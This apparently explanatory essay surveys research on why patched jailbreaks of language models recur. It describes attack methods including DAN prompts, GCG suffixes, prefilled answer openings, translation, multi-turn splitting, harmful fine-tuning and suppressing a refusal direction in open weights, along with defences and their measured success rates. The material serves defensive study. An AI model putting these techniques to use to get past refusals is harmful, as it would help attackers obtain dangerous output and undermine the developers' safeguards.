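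Software developers use regression tests to protect old patches. After fixing a bug with names longer than 100 characters, a programmer writes a test that enters a 101-character name, and the company runs it before every release. Code that nobody has changed usually keeps working, so a few tests can cover a lot. Retraining a model, however, can change its answer to any prompt. An old jailbreak may still fail while a reworded version that used to fail now works.

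Even testing the exact old prompt takes many attempts. If a jailbreak has returned and now works 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Sangfor's checks before each release come closest to the software practice, but they are easier to apply to a classifier that only blocks or allows than to a model that holds a conversation.

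### Who receives the patch

Developers of hosted models have a large advantage over software companies because the model runs on the developer's computers, so a patch can protect every user at once. When Fable 5 returned, nobody had to install the new classifier. Attackers also can't compare the old and new versions line by line, although they can send prompts and see which ones still work.

Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws is also weaker when a company can fix a flaw without revealing it, as he notes. If a tester reports a jailbreak privately and the developer patches it for everyone before it becomes public, C_pub (the harm from attacks after disclosure) can be close to zero, so reporting is worthwhile even if attackers probably wouldn't have found the jailbreak. C_pub will be higher if the patch stops only the reported wording and the method leaks.

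The advantage disappears if the old model stays available. Developers often keep offering dated snapshots because customers have built products around them and don't want the answers to change. OpenAI's November 2023 patch against DAN prompts, for example, did not protect customers who stayed on the June snapshot of GPT-3.5. In a chat service with several models, an attacker can choose the weakest one that is capable enough for the task.

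Released weights are even harder to patch. Meta can publish a safer Llama, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A company running an old copy is like an administrator who hasn't installed a patch, except that switching to the new model may alter every answer its product gives. An attacker has no reason to switch. With ordinary software, the victim usually runs the vulnerable program and wants it fixed, but someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a fraud benefits from the weakness.

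### Adversarial examples in computer vision

Image classifiers are a closer precedent than viruses or operating systems because, like language models, they learn their behaviour from examples and have no faulty line of code to correct. In 2013, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. Many researchers proposed defences, and others kept breaking them.

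Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten methods for detecting pictures altered to fool a classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's search. An attacker usually finds the right pixel changes from the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, so the ordinary search failed even though changes that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient or averaged over the randomness, which broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

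Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed to break those specific defences, but defences still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, most of which had been tested this way in their original papers. The original attacks had often been too weak or had missed the part of the defence that mattered. Carlini also worked on the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which did much the same to 12 defences for language models.

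Adversarial training held up better. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues generated new attacks against a classifier throughout its training and taught it to label the altered pictures correctly. On a standard set of small pictures, the trained classifier labelled about 46% correctly under a strong attack, compared with less than 4% for an ordinary classifier of the same size. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to 87%. Athalye and colleagues tried to break this defence too, but could not get accuracy under attack much below the published figure.

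The method needs a precise limit on what the attacker may do. In this test, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the researchers could search for the worst picture within that limit and train on it. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because an attacker can change the language, the tense or the whole story around a request. A developer who trains against one kind of change, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with the past tense, cannot measure how different the next one will be.

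## A gap in the training data or a property of learned refusal

Developers cannot train a model on every future jailbreak. This would matter less if learning to resist many known attacks also made a model resist new ones. How likely that is depends on why patched jailbreaks return.

If gaps in the training data are the cause, training a model on more kinds of attack should also protect it against kinds that weren't in the training data. For example, a restaurant chatbot trained to withhold a sauce recipe from users who pose as retired cooks, ask in Zulu or write in verse should also be harder to trick with a crossword clue. If learned refusal is weak, each addition should protect only against similar attacks, or make the chatbot refuse so often that it turns away ordinary questions about the menu.

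Experimental results rarely match either prediction exactly. After broader training, new attacks usually work less often but don't stop working. The interpretation then depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks and how the model responds to harmless requests.

### Twenty rewordings and 7,240 combinations

Attackers can combine techniques. Suppose there are 20 ways to reword a request, such as translation, the past tense and verse, and an attacker applies up to three of them in turn without using any twice. The order matters, because translating a poem gives a different prompt from writing a poem about a translation. The number of possible sequences is

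20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) = 20 + 380 + 6,840 = 7,240

Writing 50 training examples for each sequence of rewordings would take 362,000 examples, and adding a twenty-first rewording would create another 1,181 sequences. Many of the sequences would produce text the model can't follow. Even so, training on more attacks is practical only if resistance to some combinations carries over to the rest.

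Resistance to individual jailbreak techniques doesn't always carry over to combinations of them. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted two of Wei and colleagues' techniques much better separately than when they combined both with Base64.

### Training on thousands of tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a large test of whether more variety helps. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found about 16,850 harmful prompts that worked on a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these and used GPT-4 to find more, which gave about 5,700 groups of similar tactics. Some users put a content warning before the harmful material, blamed the model for not complying, or disguised the harm as humour.

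The researchers found only 66 to 84 groups of tactics in each of three public sets of safety training data, partly because they sampled just 500 prompts from each set. But the prompts from real conversations also contained about six tactics each, compared with about two in the training data, so public refusal data evidently had large gaps.

Language models then rewrote harmful and harmless requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. The researchers trained Llama 2 (7B), before any refusal training, on 300,000 ordinary examples and up to 200,000 safety examples. The full safety set had equal numbers of direct harmful, direct harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless requests.

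| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests (HarmBench), ASR | DAN prompts, ASR | New disguised harmful requests, ASR | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
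| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

With all four kinds, the model resisted almost all the new disguised requests, although it can't have seen most combinations of tactics. About 5,700 groups of tactics make roughly 16 million pairs. The 50,000 disguised harmful requests in the training data could have contained at most about a million of these pairs, even if each request had used seven tactics and no pair had appeared twice. The model also can't have succeeded just by recognising the style of the rewritten prompts, because it answered nearly all the harmless requests that had been rewritten the same way.

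This is good evidence that resistance carries over to new mixtures of known tactics, but weaker evidence about unseen families, because the same method produced the training and test prompts. On the DAN prompts, which came from a separate collection, the success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. But people often pasted such prompts into chatbots, so some may also have been in the conversations that supplied the tactics.

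The older public data included DAN prompts. Training on it more than halved their success rate but barely affected other disguised requests, as the weak-refusal explanation predicts. But the researchers suspect a different cause, because much of the data came from comparisons between two answers, and the preferred answer was not necessarily good enough to imitate.

Harmless examples helped in two ways, as they had with Sangfor's classifier. Without them, the model refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests, a loss of usefulness that the weak-refusal explanation predicts. Adding them almost eliminated this over-refusal and cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 36.7% to 14.0%. A model that has to answer harmless requests in the same disguises may learn to look for harm, which new attacks share with old ones, instead of the disguise.

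The model's scores on two tests of general conversation stayed about the same or improved. Adding 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests appropriately.

### An attacker rewarded for variety

A fixed collection of tactics becomes outdated. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead alternated between training an attacking model and a defending model, as Wang and colleagues had done. Yu, Wen and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with this method. The attacker may settle on a few successful tricks, so the defender learns to resist only those, and the defender may forget how to resist earlier attacks.

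To encourage variety, Yu and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles. The attacker earned a larger reward when its attack fell into one of the emptier of the 120 cells. To prevent forgetting, they stored successful attacks and regularly tried them again on the defender. For an attack with *s* recorded successes and *f* failures, they estimated the chance that it still worked as

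(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack with one success starts at 2/3. Old results count for less each round because the defender keeps changing. The defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, so it cannot succeed by refusing everything.

They then tested the defender against five automated attacks it had not been trained on, using HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 (7B), before / after | Llama 3.1 (8B), before / after |
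|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 25.6% / 12.2% | 26.7% / 5.6% |
| GCG | 43.9% / 10.3% | 20.6% / 2.2% |
| PAIR | 44.4% / 17.8% | 37.2% / 7.2% |
| TAP | 63.8% / 33.4% | 45.9% / 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% / 22.2% | 34.7% / 7.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% / 42.8% | 59.7% / 22.8% |

Every attack became less successful. Qwen answered as many harmless requests as before, Llama answered slightly fewer, and both kept most of their general abilities. These results favour the training-gap explanation, especially because the attacks included PAIR and TAP, which revise their prompts in response to the model they attack.

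Attacks on Qwen still often succeed after training, and protection seems to depend on how closely an attack resembles the training attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo to similar combinations that the attacker produced late in training. They also tried an attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages, whereas every training attack used a single message. With ten strategies allowed per request, it succeeded on 94.9% of requests to Qwen before training and 79.1% afterwards. The share of individual strategies that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5%.

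GCG doesn't fit this pattern. Its strings of odd characters look nothing like the training attacks, yet its success rate on Qwen fell by about three-quarters. After training, GCG did no better than a plain request. GCG doesn't disguise the harmful request, so a model that refuses plain requests more reliably may also resist GCG.

The defender may also have become too specialised in resisting its training partner. In a test with 600 requests to Qwen, the trained attacker succeeded on 5.3% and an untrained one on 10.3%. A likely explanation is that the defender had learned the trained attacker's habits. Yu and colleagues take the result as evidence of a strong defence, since the trained attacker succeeded on an average of 67.7% of requests to four other models, but a strong defence alone wouldn't explain why the untrained attacker did better.

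The choice of judge also matters here. Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier that supplied the training reward, rated the defender's answers harmful on 0.9% of plain HarmBench requests after training, while GPT-4o rated them harmful on 12.2%. The two tests may have used different subsets of HarmBench, but the defender may also have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe.

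### One direction for refusal

The main evidence that refusal itself is weak comes from studying the models' internals. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. When they suppressed it, the model answered many harmful requests and kept most of its other abilities. They could also make the model refuse harmless requests by strengthening the direction. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying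 that yoga could be dangerous.

In a preliminary analysis, they also found that GCG suffixes interfere with this direction. If many kinds of jailbreak work by weakening the same signal, a developer could patch one after another without strengthening the signal.

But the existence of such a direction doesn't show why a particular jailbreak works. If every smoke detector in a building uses the same wire to set off the alarm, anyone who can reach the wire can silence the whole system. But a fire in the attic may also go unnoticed because the attic has no detector. A gap in refusal training would be like the missing detector, because the model has not learned to produce the refusal signal for that kind of prompt. Someone who can only type prompts has no direct access to the activations, so Arditi and colleagues' result is most worrying for models with open weights.

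A single direction also does not fully explain refusal. On Llama 2 (7B), suppressing the direction led to harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with Meta's default one. Ifebi and colleagues cite later work by Wollschläger and others, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where a model lacks an ability or the question is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, though the safety refusals were more like one another than like the rest. Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which made it less useful.

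### Requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers

A model may fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because recognising it doesn't lead to a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. The harmfulness signal was at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal was at the formatting markers that come after it.

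The two signals usually agreed, except when the model made a mistake. Many harmful requests that a model answered still had a strong harmfulness signal, while harmless requests that it refused, such as those from XSTest, usually had a weak one. This fits Röttger and colleagues' suspicion that dangerous-sounding words can trigger refusals of harmless questions.

To check that the signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether various requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Strengthening the harmfulness signal for a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". The refusal signal therefore seems to control whether the model declines, not how harmful it judges the request to be.

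GCG suffixes and prompt templates mainly reduced the refusal signal, and the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive arguments sometimes reduced the harmfulness signal too, as if the model now classified the request as acceptable.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They tested it on jailbreaks that had got past each model's refusals and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier.

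| Successful jailbreaks detected, Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| Persuasion | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Prompt templates | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |

Latent Guard could often identify these jailbreaks as harmful from the model's activations, even though all of them had defeated the same model's refusals. For the attacks it identified, the weakness is in the link between recognizing harm and refusing. This is a property of how the model refuses, but better training might still strengthen the link. These jailbreaks were designed to defeat refusals, so an attacker who targeted Latent Guard might get past it more easily.

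Other attacks seem to prevent the model from detecting harmful requests at all, as translation into Yoruba or Zulu seemed to do in the models that Ifebi and colleagues studied. Strengthening the link between detecting harm and refusing wouldn't help if the model doesn't detect the harm.

### The first few words of an answer

Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that a model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a harmful answer is a product:

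P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training has reduced the chance that a model begins a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000, but not the 70% chance that it continues once it has begun. The model will then almost never give a harmful answer, but an attacker who can force the opening will succeed 70% of the time.

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers before and after safety training. The predictions differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Starting answers with a short apology also reproduced much of the effect of safety training. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. This fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

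Several kinds of attack exploit the way refusal depends on the opening of the answer. Some services let a customer write the start of the model's answer, so an attacker can write one that agrees to the request. GCG usually searches for a suffix to the prompt that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. Someone who keeps sampling answers may eventually get one that doesn't begin with a refusal.

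Qi and colleagues trace shallow refusal, which looks like a property of the model, to the way developers train it. People who write example refusals have no reason to write one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. Training by reward has the same gap, because once a model reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening and so gets no penalty for what it would write next.

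### Training beyond the opening

Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap on the chat version of Llama 2 (7B). They made 256 training examples in which an answer could begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour.

| Attack on Llama 2 | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
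| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training examples contained no GCG suffixes, so some protection carried over to a different kind of attack. But all three kinds of attack depend on avoiding a refusal at the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues did not test translation or the past tense, either of which may prevent the model from recognising the request as harmful.

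*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a more gradual form of training that extends further into the answer. It reduced the probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as much as a standard method did. It also improved resistance to attacks that supply the start of the answer.

A developer could also use the model's own internal signal of harm to stop an answer partway through. This would work much like a classifier that reads the output, but without running a second model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. It is strongest if the developer inserts the formatting markers that normally open the model's turn.

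Some methods train the activations directly. Circuit Breakers is meant to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful output, so that the model can't complete the answer. In principle, this should work on unseen disguises, because the answer is harmful however the request is worded. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time. Training on activations can evidently leave gaps too, which an attacker may find by searching.

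Deeper refusals can also break when an attacker can fine-tune the model. Six small training steps on harmful examples raised the original Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues' deeper training made the model somewhat more durable but didn't prevent such attacks. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of the answers, the same kind of attack produced harmful answers only 4.6% of the time. A company could impose this limit in its own fine-tuning service, but not on people who download the weights and train the model themselves.

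### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that some weakness will remain after any training that only makes bad behaviour less likely. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The paper treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊, where α is the weight of P₋ before the user types anything. Under the paper's assumptions, if α is above zero, however small, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋ alone.

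The reason is that every sentence in a prompt is evidence about which source the text came from. After a prompt *s*, the odds in favour of the bad source are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose α, the starting weight of the bad source, is one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as probable under the bad source. Six sentences bring the odds to about even, and nine bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bad source. More safety training helps surprisingly little in this model. With a starting weight of one in a thousand, the attacker would need three sentences to reach even odds, so making the bad source a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt.

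The proof requires the two sources to remain distinguishable. On average, each new sentence from the bad source must favour that source over the other by at least a fixed amount, however much text precedes it. The bad source must also behave badly on average. With some extra assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective system prompt and to conversations made up of short messages. They also show that picking the best of several answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

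The theorem alone gives little idea of how long an attacker's prompt must be in practice, because the length depends on how distinguishable the sources are. If each sentence is only 1% more probable under the bad source, the attacker needs about 1,400 sentences to reach even odds. If the difference is smaller, the prompt may not fit in the model's context window. Wolf and colleagues built prompts that made Llama models misbehave, and they found early signs that training by reward may make bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt.

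The theorem is also about something different from a successful jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour by the average quality of single sentences, so a model that starts insulting the user may count as misaligned. An attacker who wants working instructions for a weapon needs a correct answer to a particular request and must get it past any separate classifier. Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the theorem rules out a perfect defence under its assumptions but doesn't show how good an imperfect one can be.

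### Refusal that inherits the limits of its examples

A middle view fits most of these results. A model learns from examples to refuse, and it refuses new prompts only to the extent that it treats them like those examples. More varied training data can make it refuse a much wider range of prompts, but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse prompts that differ in some new way.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) supports this view by measuring how safety training changes a model's weights. The change affected jailbreak prompts much as it affected safe requests, and the similarity increased with the strength of the attack. Training altered how the model handled plain harmful requests, but that effect didn't carry over to disguised ones.

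Prompts can fall outside a model's safety training examples even when their writers aren't trying to deceive it. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) reports that models that refuse a harmful request may answer naturally worded prompts on related subjects. The researchers suggest adding such prompts to the training data.

The middle view also explains why some patches generalize further than others. Mismatched generalization accounts for many of the gaps. The past-tense patch worked on new requests but also blocked harmless ones, perhaps because its harmless training examples didn't match the attack. Peng and colleagues' classifier blocked unseen variants because it started from a model that already recognised many harmful requests.

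If this view is right, developers could rewrite unfamiliar prompts to resemble the training examples instead of adding examples for every form. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) compared requests with the same meaning but different structures, such as one message or several, and English or a translation, and found that models handled them differently. The paper proposes a guardrail that rewrites each input in a structure that is easier to assess, much as an antivirus emulator runs a virus until it decrypts itself. The guardrail still depends on a rewriting model that can understand the input, whether it is in Zulu, a poem or a crossword clue.

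### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could train copies of a model on, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 attack families, keeping the total number of examples and everything else the same and including harmless requests in every form. Adaptive attackers would then test each copy using families that none of the copies had seen. If training gaps are the main problem, the attack success rate should keep falling as the number of families grows. If refusal is inherently weak, the rate should level off well above zero or fall only when over-refusal rises. *WildTeaming at Scale* varied the amount of data but not the number of families, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

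Researchers could also test combinations by training a model on 20 rewordings separately and then trying a random sample of the 7,220 sequences of two or three. If 300 sampled sequences all failed, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the sequences worked. That would be strong evidence that resistance carries over to combinations, although up to 72 sequences could still work and an attacker might find one.

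When an unseen attack succeeds, researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' method to check whether the model recognised the harm, then add examples of other attacks to the training data and see what changes. If the harmfulness signal was missing and the new examples restore it, the model lacked suitable training data. If the signal was already strong and the model still doesn't refuse after the added training, the problem is in how refusal works.

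Comparing refusal with a harmless habit learned from the same number of examples would also help. Researchers could train the restaurant's chatbot to add an allergy warning to every answer about the menu, then ask about the menu in Zulu, in verse and in the past tense. If the warnings disappeared as often as refusals do, the weakness would come from learning by example in general. If the chatbot kept giving the warnings but still revealed the recipe, the weakness would be specific to refusal, perhaps because refusal conflicts with the model's training to follow instructions.
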